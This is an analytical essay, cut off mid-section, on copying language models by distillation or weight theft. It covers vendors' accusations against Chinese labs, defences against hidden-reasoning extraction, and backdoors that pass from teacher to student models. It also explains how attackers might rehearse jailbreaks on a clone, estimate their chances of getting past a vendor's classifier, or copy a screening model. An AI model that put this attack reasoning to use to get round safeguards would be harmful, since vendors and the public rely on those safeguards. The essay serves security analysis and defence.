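Most of the known copying of language models is commercial. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage". The NSA, CISA and FBI say that it gave Chinese companies significantly shorter development times and lower training costs. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. American companies do it too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI.

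A company like this wants the original's good answers so that it can sell a better product, and it would gain much less from attacking the original. It could publish an embarrassing jailbreak and hope that customers switched, but it would risk a lawsuit and the loss of the accounts it uses for copying. It also needs the vendor's next model to train its own. Any flaw that the clone shares with the original may well be in the company's own product too, since that product learned from the same answers, so the company would have to fix its own model before exposing the vendor's.

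Rivals sometimes attack safeguards to copy more. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese company MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. A company willing to do that might rehearse such tricks on a copy, though the agencies' example doesn't involve one. Google Threat Intelligence Group holds that extraction doesn't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services. That reasonably describes the copying itself, but it doesn't cover what someone might do with the copy later.

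### Criminals and states

Criminals have other reasons to attack a model and fewer means of copying one. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that they struggle to develop their own models and rely on commercial ones. For example, it found that Xanthorox, a hacking tool advertised as a custom AI running on its own servers, actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. People who can't build a model are unlikely to clone one just to practise jailbreaks when they can steal an API key or use a public model.

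This changes when the model's job is to stop fraud. A fraudster trying to get past an invoice company's forgery detector gains nothing from a chatbot's capabilities. He makes money from each forgery that passes, so he has a reason to buy or build a copy of the detector, which is probably small enough to copy cheaply.

A state has the resources to steal weights and can wait before using what it finds. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the advanced persistent threat groups it tracks, which are well-resourced hacking groups that often work for governments. State-backed groups used Gemini as a tool, for example to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. Anthropic found similar use of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

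A state might still want a copy, as one of Anthropic's cases shows. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether known security products detected its malware, and rewrite the malware until it went undetected. The group prepared it for live operations only after that. A group that already tests its attacks against its targets' defences could use a cloned model in the same way.

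A state that finds a flaw could also save it for a crisis, leaving the vendor nothing to observe until then. The lack of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence about states than about criminals, who need to earn money from what they find.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The sceptics' last argument comes from cryptography. In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. A cipher is a method of scrambling messages, and the key is a secret value that determines how it scrambles each one. An army can't expect to hide a method that all its clerks use, but it can change a key quickly.

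This works because knowing the method of a good cipher doesn't help anyone guess the key. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applied a related rule to trained models: the design of security mechanisms should not be secret. A vendor can't count on secrecy, since outsiders may obtain the model or train a substitute. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that relying on secrecy can give a false sense of security. By this reasoning, a service that becomes unsafe when someone copies its model was already unsafe, and the vendor should focus on removing the flaws.

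That is good advice on design, but a model's weights are harder to replace than a cipher's key. An army that loses a key can issue a new, unrelated one, while a vendor that loses its weights has to train a new model. Training is slow and expensive, and a model trained on similar data by similar methods may have the same flaws. Some trained flaws have no known repair. The weights also help the attacker in a way that a cipher's design doesn't, because he can use them to compute which inputs will make the model fail.

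A defense meant to work even against someone who holds a model's weights can still rely on secrecy. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* notes that training on adversarial inputs often leaves the model's flaws in place and only hides the signal that one method of attack uses to find them. An attacker with a different method can still find them.

Current models don't meet Kerckhoffs's standard, so keeping the weights secret gives the vendor some protection, though the vendor shouldn't depend on it. This is compatible with the principle as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* presents it, since the paper says that openness about security doesn't require disclosing every detail. Anthropic's September 2026 statement that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable was about computers connected to the internet, whose owners can often install a patch once someone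 finds the fault.

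## The view that the clone itself is the greater danger

The large American developers and the US security agencies worry more about what people can do with the copy itself than about how it helps them attack the original. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, gives the example of an attacker who distils a model's hacking skills and then uses the clone in cyberattacks that the original would have refused to help with. He no longer needs the original, so it doesn't matter to him whether the two models share any blind spots.

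This argument assumes less than the four-premise one. It requires only that the clone have a dangerous skill, lack the safeguards that limited that skill's use, and serve the attacker better than any other model he could get. The harm also falls on different people. Exploiting a fault in the original hurts the vendor and its customers, while a clone that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers harms people who may never have heard of the vendor.

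The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, makes the same case in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that foreign laboratories could feed the copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that the risk multiplies if they publish the weights. There is some evidence of military use. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports that the Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek.

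Missing safeguards probably mattered little in that case, because an army that holds a model's weights can decide what the model refuses. Distillation gives a state a more capable model sooner. The loss of safeguards matters more with criminals, who use whatever model they can download.

The companies that make this argument also compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic says distillation reinforces the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It may be right, but much of the evidence comes from the vendors' own logs.

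### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on 23 February 2026. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from partners who had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

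*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic made the accusation in a letter to US senators, according to *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, a Russian-language RTVI report relaying the Washington Post. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.AI to those accused and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

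OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. It concerned hidden reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers and which OpenAI shows to users only in summary. The campaign ran from 1 July to 28 July, according to an agency report in The Tribune, *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether all the operators belonged to one group.

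| Accuser and date (2026) | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, 23 February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, 23 February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic in June, as RTVI reports | Alibaba | 28.8 million requests from about 25,000 accounts |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September | These four, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 |
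| OpenAI on 30 September, as The Tribune reports | People associated with Moonshot AI, for a core part | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July |

These figures overlap and count different things, so they can't be added together. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model. Even a small part of what the companies collected would be a lot of training data.

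However, some of the traffic may have had another purpose. 24tv.ua's *Афера десятилетия* relays a later report in which Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi models. Anthropic counted over 23 million such requests between May and July 2026, and another 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. A company can train on those answers, but it may also just be buying a better service than its own. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much a clone learned.

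### Replies and evidence

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that month that it was too soon to know whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese officials in Chengdu the same month. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that the Chinese side called distillation a common way to develop AI and offered to act on proven cases of theft. People in China's AI industry credited their progress to better algorithms and model designs.

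The public has little evidence for checking the attributions. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI also didn't say how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and reported the weakness to all three companies. Their work shows that the extraction was possible, but it doesn't identify who did it.

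In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But they also say R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, so the original R1 can't have been distilled from it. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

There is better evidence for distillation that researchers did openly. Mediafax reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found the practice spreading from universities into Chinese industry. In a 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. This shows that Chinese researchers distilled American models, as developers elsewhere do, but it isn't evidence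 of fraudulent accounts or secret campaigns by the six companies.

It is even harder to establish how much the accused companies gained. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science and lag on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or that they spent their limited budgets on the skills that sell. CNAS still sees the companies' persistence as a sign that distillation helps, because such large campaigns would be a serious mistake if it didn't.

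### Why a clone learns skill more readily than refusal

A company that wants a better programming assistant sends programming problems to the original model, which rarely has reason to refuse them, so the training data contains few refusals. The company will probably discard any refusals it does get, because they don't solve the problems. To collect refusals on purpose, it would have to send thousands of forbidden requests, which would attract the vendor's attention.

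Finding a fault in a program takes much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI says that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may therefore learn skills that also apply to attacks. So even a vendor that refuses every dangerous request can pass on part of a dangerous skill through its harmless answers.

Safeguards outside the model are even less likely to carry over to the clone. If a classifier blocks a request, the person collecting answers gets an error message and leaves it out of the training data.

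A clone's developer can add its own safeguards and choose what they cover. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek worked on what its model should avoid, but it was concerned with different dangers than Anthropic.

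There is less direct evidence on whether refusals transfer. Penligent, a security vendor, describes a study by CTGT in which a student improved in the subject it was taught but showed no statistically significant sign of copying the teacher's selective responses to sensitive prompts. This result doesn't rule out a small effect. The teacher may not have caused the improvement, since a student trained on hints it had generated itself did almost as well.

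Penligent also warns against turning this into a rule. In other experiments, student models picked up hidden traits from a teacher model's code, its reasoning and numbers it had generated. Whether a trait transfers seems to depend heavily on how the two models are related and how the developer trains the student. So a clone may inherit traits its developer never intended to copy, while lacking the refusals that the original's vendor worked hardest on.

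### What the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning partly because it makes good training data. To measure the effect of hiding it, OpenAI trained two student models from the same starting model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw what users normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use. The other had the exact reasoning.

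OpenAI then gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns rewards for correct answers. It ran two cybersecurity tests on them before and after, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The budget is the amount of output a student could use while working, and the largest was about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

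| Test | Reinforcement learning | Budget | Student with summaries | Student with exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact reasoning gave the student a clear advantage on both tests with the largest budget, but the student that had seen only summaries did better with a small one. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that, after the additional training, the exact reasoning helped only at the largest budget. A student that has learned to work through problems at length may run out of room on a small budget, though the scores alone can't confirm this. OpenAI concluded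 that protecting the reasoning can limit how much skill transfers, and it plans to repeat the study with other students and training methods.

The SEC-bench Pro scores are less reassuring than that conclusion. The student trained without the exact reasoning scored 1.5% at first and 30.6% after a light round of reinforcement learning. That was still about eight points below the student trained with the exact reasoning, but an attacker who can do the extra training can reach most of that student's score without it. The study also compares two students of the same teacher, so it measures what the exact reasoning adds, not what distillation adds as a whole. Measuring the effect of distillation would require a student that had the same reinforcement learning but no teacher.

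Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they found that some defences that seem to work right after distillation fail once the attacker trains the student further. Using data easily available from current services, they improved a student's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks do by extracting the full hidden reasoning. If that holds for hacking skills too, hiding the reasoning is more likely to delay a determined copier than to stop one.

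### Weak safeguards don't prove distillation

Government tests confirm that a capable model can have weak safeguards. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1-0528, a DeepSeek model, with a common jailbreaking technique. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those models are now old, but newer ones are more capable. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with open weights, to be more than twice as capable with attack code as its predecessor.

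Neither result shows where the models got their skills. A developer that wants a model to refuse has to collect examples of forbidden requests, train the model to turn them down and check that it still answers legitimate ones. If the developer skips this work to save money or time, or because it disagrees about what to forbid, the model will have weak safeguards even if the developer has never sent a request to an American company's model.

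Weak safeguards would be evidence of distillation only if they were much more common in distilled models than in other models whose developers put as much work into safety. If the weak safeguards come from the developer's own choices, stopping distillation would not strengthen them. The benefit would be that the model is less capable.

### Risks to the clone's own users

When a vendor repairs a flaw in the original, the repair doesn't reach existing copies. A clone's owner could train the flaw out but may not know it exists.

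Someone may also have planted a flaw on purpose. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger, then does what the attacker wants. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) examined whether a teacher's backdoor passes to its students. Earlier backdoors mostly didn't spread this way because their triggers were rare words that hardly ever appear in distillation data. The teacher therefore never displayed the planted behavior while the student was learning.

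The researchers then built a trigger from several words, each common in such data. A single one of these words didn't set off the backdoor in the teacher, but it affected the teacher's answers enough for a student to learn the backdoor from them. The researchers tested this in four families of language models, with some backdoors that removed refusals and others that changed the content of answers.

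In that experiment the attacker controlled the teacher. A developer who distils a free model of unknown origin runs that risk. A leading vendor is less likely to plant a backdoor in its service, because doing so would endanger its own customers. If a company buys its access through a reseller, a dishonest reseller is a more plausible culprit, since it could alter the answers it passes along.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a milder form of tampering, in which vendors subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make copying less useful. People who used the resulting clone would get a deliberately worsened model, and honest customers who looked suspicious would get worse answers too.

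Users can also be wrong about which model they are using. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly forwarded user requests to Claude, which is run by an American company. 24tv.ua reports that these requests included passwords, company secrets and, in one case, working access keys to a Russian defence ministry database.

### How far vendors can prevent copying

OpenAI reports that reasoning is much harder to extract from GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026, than from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. It tested this with six attacking models that adapted their approach as they went and used only what an outside customer could see. It reports that attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate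 fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to 日本時事新聞.

At the first rate, 16,000 attempts would yield roughly 8,600 pieces of reasoning, compared with 32 at the second. But OpenAI ran the test itself. It also changed both the model and the safeguards between the two measurements, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the safeguards. Attackers may also find methods that the six models didn't try.

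OpenAI made this improvement by training the model to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, and by adding classifiers that check requests and outputs, including data the model sends to other software. It also tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer's software rewrites an earlier message, the service now discards the reasoning that came after it. 日本時事新聞 notes that this can take up honest developers' time, cost them money and make answers worse.

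OpenAI did not say how often it blocked legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic, which announced similar defences on 12 October, put its rate below 0.1%. It also said that the amount of reasoning people extracted through its own platform had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, or more.

A vendor can apply such checks only to requests it can see. Many customers reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share their requests or the model's answers with the model's developer. CNAS points out that a company that spreads its requests over several cloud services therefore leaves each with only part of the pattern. CNAS wants the companies to share warning signs and the government to sanction resellers abroad. But US export rules don't currently treat remote use of a model as a controlled item, so American companies might still be free to process a blacklisted reseller's requests.

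Hiding the reasoning also doesn't protect the answers, which the vendor has to give to its customers. An AI company may not need to request these answers itself. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a large market of resellers who offer access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price to customers including professors, students and hobby programmers. According to Qian, logs of these customers' conversations may now be bought and sold for uses ranging from model training to targeted fraud.

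Anyone who buys such logs gets real users' questions with the original's answers. The vendor sees only ordinary people asking for help with their work, so a classifier that looks for extraction attempts has nothing to detect. Banning the accounts doesn't stop the trade. CNAS reports that one reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. The reselling is well documented, but Qian is more cautious about the sale of logs, and nobody outside the trade knows how much of the logged data ends up in training data. The logs lack the original's hidden reasoning, but results from Javaheri and colleagues suggest that a buyer could manage without it.

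Copying can continue after the first clone. Once one company has trained a model on the original's answers and published that model, other developers can distil it without sending any requests to the original's vendor.

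## What testing a copy can and cannot show

An attacker who uses a clone to study the original has to account for differences between the two that someone who only wants to use the clone can ignore. What the attacker can learn from testing a copy depends on whether they stole the weights, distilled a clone or downloaded an open relative.

### Calculations on stolen weights

Suppose the fraudster has the invoice company's weights and a forged scan of a million pixels. The model gives the scan a score, where higher means "genuine", and he wants to raise it by making some pixels slightly lighter or darker. On the live service, he would have to change one pixel at a time and see whether the score moved, which would take a million requests and work only if the service showed him a score. With the weights, he can calculate the effect of all the pixels together, using about as much computation as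 running the model a few times. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per pixel that gives the direction and strength of that pixel's effect.

Here gᵢ is the effect on the score per unit change in pixel i, and ε is the most the attacker allows himself to change any pixel. For small changes, the score moves by roughly the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its gᵢ. It rises most, by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …), if he moves every pixel by ε in the direction that helps. If all million effects have the same size g, that rise is 1,000,000 × ε × g. If he moved each pixel by ε in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 1,000 × ε × g, because 1,000 is the square root of a million. The gradient therefore makes the alteration a thousand times as effective without changing any pixel more. Real models are less regular, but the arithmetic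 shows why a directed search finds faults that random testing misses.

Gradients are harder to use against text because text changes in whole tokens. An attacker can use the gradient to pick promising substitutions but still has to test them. An attacker who has the weights can run as many tests as their computers allow.

He can also look inside the model. Each layer of a neural network passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. He can compare the activations for an input the model gets wrong with those for a similar input it gets right, to see where they start to differ. This may help him understand a fault he has already found.

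### A blind spot in a Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed how much an attacker can find by running a copy. The researchers attacked KataGo, which plays the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time and plays far better than any human. Anyone can download it, so the researchers had an exact copy, but they only ran it on positions they chose and didn't use its weights directly. They called this gray-box access.

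KataGo's developer had trained it by having it play against itself. The researchers trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. Before each move, the adversary looked ahead through possible continuations, choosing its own moves with its own network and running the copy to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore didn't have to play well in general, as long as it found positions in which KataGo made mistakes. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers began with earlier, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

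Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, they repeated the search and found a different flaw. The second adversary, which took about 14% as much computing as KataGo, led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

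The table shows how often the second adversary won. "Steps" is the number of look-ahead steps its opponent took before each move, and more steps make a program stronger. The adversary had never played Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, which are other superhuman Go programs, during training.

| Opponent | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no look-ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo, 4,096 steps | 1,000 | 97.3% |
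| KataGo, 1 million steps | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo, 10 million steps | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 142 | 3.5% |

Amateur players beat the same adversary, so it wasn't winning by skill. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it widely, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before a directed search found them.

Games played by humans show that the flaw carried over to other programs more than the last two rows suggest. Against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary was still using KataGo to predict its opponent's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring himself. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that someone else ran on a public Go server. He also beat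 Leela Zero at 100,000 steps per move, and other players used the method against ELF OpenGo and two other programs, FineArt and Sai.

The automated attack was closely fitted to KataGo, but many Go programs shared the weakness it exploited. An attacker who understands why an attack works can adapt it to a target on which the original version fails. Most experiments measure the share of attacks that transfer unchanged, so they can understate how much the attacker has learned. Go is a favourable case for adapting attacks, because a person can see a ring of stones and build one, whereas people may be unable to describe what a million slightly altered pixels have in common.

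The researchers looked at KataGo's activations only after they had found the flaw. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply in layer 26. The same groups had changed in a version of KataGo that its developer later trained on ring positions. The attack had required unlimited trials but not access to the weights, which helped the researchers explain it.

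### How closely distilled clones match

The second adversary won nearly every game because it had practised on the exact model it played. An attacker with a distilled clone doesn't have that advantage, so he needs to know how similar the clone is to the original. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of extracting a language model from its text answers. Their original was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and each clone started as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the original and each clone 3,000 new prompts and compared the answers.

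Fidelity was measured with BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning and wording. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score around 0 means the texts are about as similar as unrelated ones. Four of the six methods were tested with different numbers of queries.

| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (trains on the original's answers) | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
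| SODA (also trains the clone to prefer those answers to its own) | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching (keeps only the extracted answer text) | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS (asks follow-up questions) | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

More queries didn't make any of these clones noticeably more faithful, and three of the four became much less so. The SeqKD and SODA clones began to repeat themselves at 10,000 queries, which suggests a training problem rather than a natural limit on copying. Model Leeching, the method Mindgard used on ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, produced a clone that lost the original's writing style because it had trained on bare answers. At 1,000 queries, that clone still did about as well as the best clones on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

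At 100 queries, all four scores were almost the same. The original and the starting model belong to the same family, so much of the similarity probably existed before any copying. A pair of models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored lower. After 1,000 queries, the three clones that Liu and colleagues tested scored between −0.02 and 0.14.

Two responses can have nearly identical wording but give different answers, such as "This invoice is genuine" and "This invoice is forged." For the Qwen models, the researchers also counted how often each model chose the same option as the original on 508 multiple-choice questions.

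| Model compared with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Same answer |
|---|---|
| SeqKD clone | 25.2% |
| SODA clone | 25.4% |
| QEDKS clone | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the clones' starting model | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from another company | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from an earlier Qwen generation | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vendor's own smaller version | 70.5% |

Two of the three clones agreed with the original less often than their starting model had. The vendor's own small model agreed far more often than any clone, although the researchers hadn't trained it on the original's answers. At this scale, an attacker who wanted a model that answered like the original would have done better to download the vendor's small model than to build a clone.

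The main weakness of this comparison is its scale. The American vendors accuse Chinese companies of collecting from 150,000 to more than 28 million exchanges, while the largest clone in the benchmark used 10,000. The researchers also trained small additions to each clone's weights instead of all the weights, and copied open models, not commercial services. We therefore can't tell from these results how faithful a large company's clone is. They do show that an attacker can't infer a clone's fidelity from the number of queries or from its scores on standard tests.

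QEDKS, the method that produced the most faithful copies, was also the easiest to detect. Two of the three detectors that Liu and colleagues tried flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, because its templates and follow-up questions form a recognisable pattern. The same two detectors flagged at most 5% of the SeqKD batches, whose questions looked like ordinary use.

### What an open relative gives away

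In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but not those of GPT-5, released the same month. The open models share several components with closed ones. According to *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's description of the models, their list of tokens extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove harmful material from the training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* adds that the last stage of training, which shapes how a model responds to users, followed a process similar to o4-mini's.

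*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the shared token list to look for faults in the closed models. A language model's weights include a row of numbers for each token, and the size of that row reflects what happened to the token during training. About 936 tokens had very small rows, probably because they never occurred in the training data. Although the list is supposed to hold common pieces of text, the tokens with unusually large rows included phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, along with fragments of Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai.

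Finke then tried some of them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". In a larger test, Finke asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both open models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest rows and name the language of each, four times per token.

Of the 49 tokens in the published results, the larger open model answered every question wrong for 26. GPT-5 also answered every question wrong for 15 of those 26, but for only 4 of the other 23. A complete failure in the open model was therefore a useful sign that GPT-5 would fail too, though the counts are rough because there were four questions per token. Claude 4, which Finke used as a control, always answered correctly, so these faults aren't common to all large models.

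Using the open model mainly saved requests. This test took about 200, whereas testing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens on GPT-5 four times each would have taken about 800,000. A reader of Finke's post objected that the size of a token's row depends on several factors and shouldn't count as conclusive evidence. The objection matters more for Finke's conclusions about the training data than for the faults themselves, which Finke checked directly on the closed models. OpenAI's documents confirm that gpt-oss shares its tokens with GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke says GPT-5 shares them too, and GPT-5's errors are consistent with that.

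Mistranslating a spam phrase does no harm, and the analysis gives no evidence that these tokens get past a safeguard. The method works because the two models share a component, so it would miss a fault that came from something OpenAI did only to GPT-5. It can also reveal facts about the vendor. Because the closed models could translate some of the phrases, Finke concluded that the phrases had appeared in their training data, and found weak evidence that some of that data came from the code-sharing site GitHub.

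### What no copy contains

A copy lacks the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that surround the original. It also lacks any hidden instructions the vendor puts before each message to tell the model how to behave, and the vendor's tools, such as web search or code execution, whose results can change the model's answer. Someone who steals the weights gets none of this unless they steal it separately.

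An attacker can try to imitate the parts of the vendor's system that his copy lacks. He can connect the copy to his own search tool and, if he learns the vendor's hidden instructions, give it those too. Account monitoring is harder to imitate because it responds to a series of requests, and he doesn't know which series would alert the vendor.

This limits how much an attacker can conclude from a successful test on a copy. As an invented example, suppose half the jailbreaks that work on the copy also work on the vendor's model, but the vendor's classifier blocks 95% of those. Each attempt on the live service then has a 2.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and the vendor closes the account after five, the attacker has about a 12% chance of getting through before he loses it. A real attacker could use what he knows about his copy to estimate the share of jailbreaks that also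 work on the vendor's model, but he would have to try the live service to learn the share that the classifier blocks.

In the Go experiments, one flaw disappeared when the model ran as part of a larger system. The first adversary, which made KataGo pass too early, won all 160 games in one test against the bare network. When KataGo used the same weights but looked ahead eight steps per move, the adversary won 15.3% of games, and at 32 steps it could no longer exploit the flaw. An attacker who had tested only the network would have thought the attack was reliable.

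A copy also lacks the vendor's later updates. During its training, the first adversary won over 90% of its games against both the newest version of KataGo and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. As Wang and colleagues kept training it against the newest version, its win rate against the older one fell to around 22%. Adversaries trained against the older version also did worse against the newest. So even an exact copy becomes a less reliable guide once the vendor changes the model, and the attacker can't tell from the copy whether that has happened.

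### Testing refusals on a clone that doesn't refuse

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a way of disguising forbidden requests will get past the original's refusals. He tries it on a distilled clone, which answers 96 of his 100 disguised requests. If the clone had already answered 95 of them without the disguise, he has learned almost nothing, because a worthless disguise would have done about as well.

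How much an attacker learns from a success on the clone depends on how much more often the clone complies with disguises that work on the original than with those that don't. Suppose the attacker thinks a new disguise has a 10% chance of working on the original. If the clone complies with 90% of the disguises that work on the original and 30% of those that don't, one success on the clone raises the attacker's estimate to 25%. If it complies with 95% of both, the estimate stays at 10%. A clone that has lost the original's refusals is like the second case, however well it copied the original's programming skill.

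An attacker could train the clone to refuse, but its refusals would then follow his own idea of what the original forbids. To copy the original's refusals, he would have to send the original many forbidden requests, which he was using the clone to avoid. Stolen weights don't have this problem because they include the trained refusals. An open-weight model from the same developer may also be more useful than a clone. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to users much as it trained o4-mini, the two may refuse in similar ways, although only tests on both could show whether the same jailbreaks work.

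### Copying the screening model

An attacker who can copy the main model might also try to copy the model that screens its requests. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that this could work. The researchers copied how five language models judge text, an ability companies use to rate other models' answers. Four were general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the fifth was a dedicated model for scoring answers.

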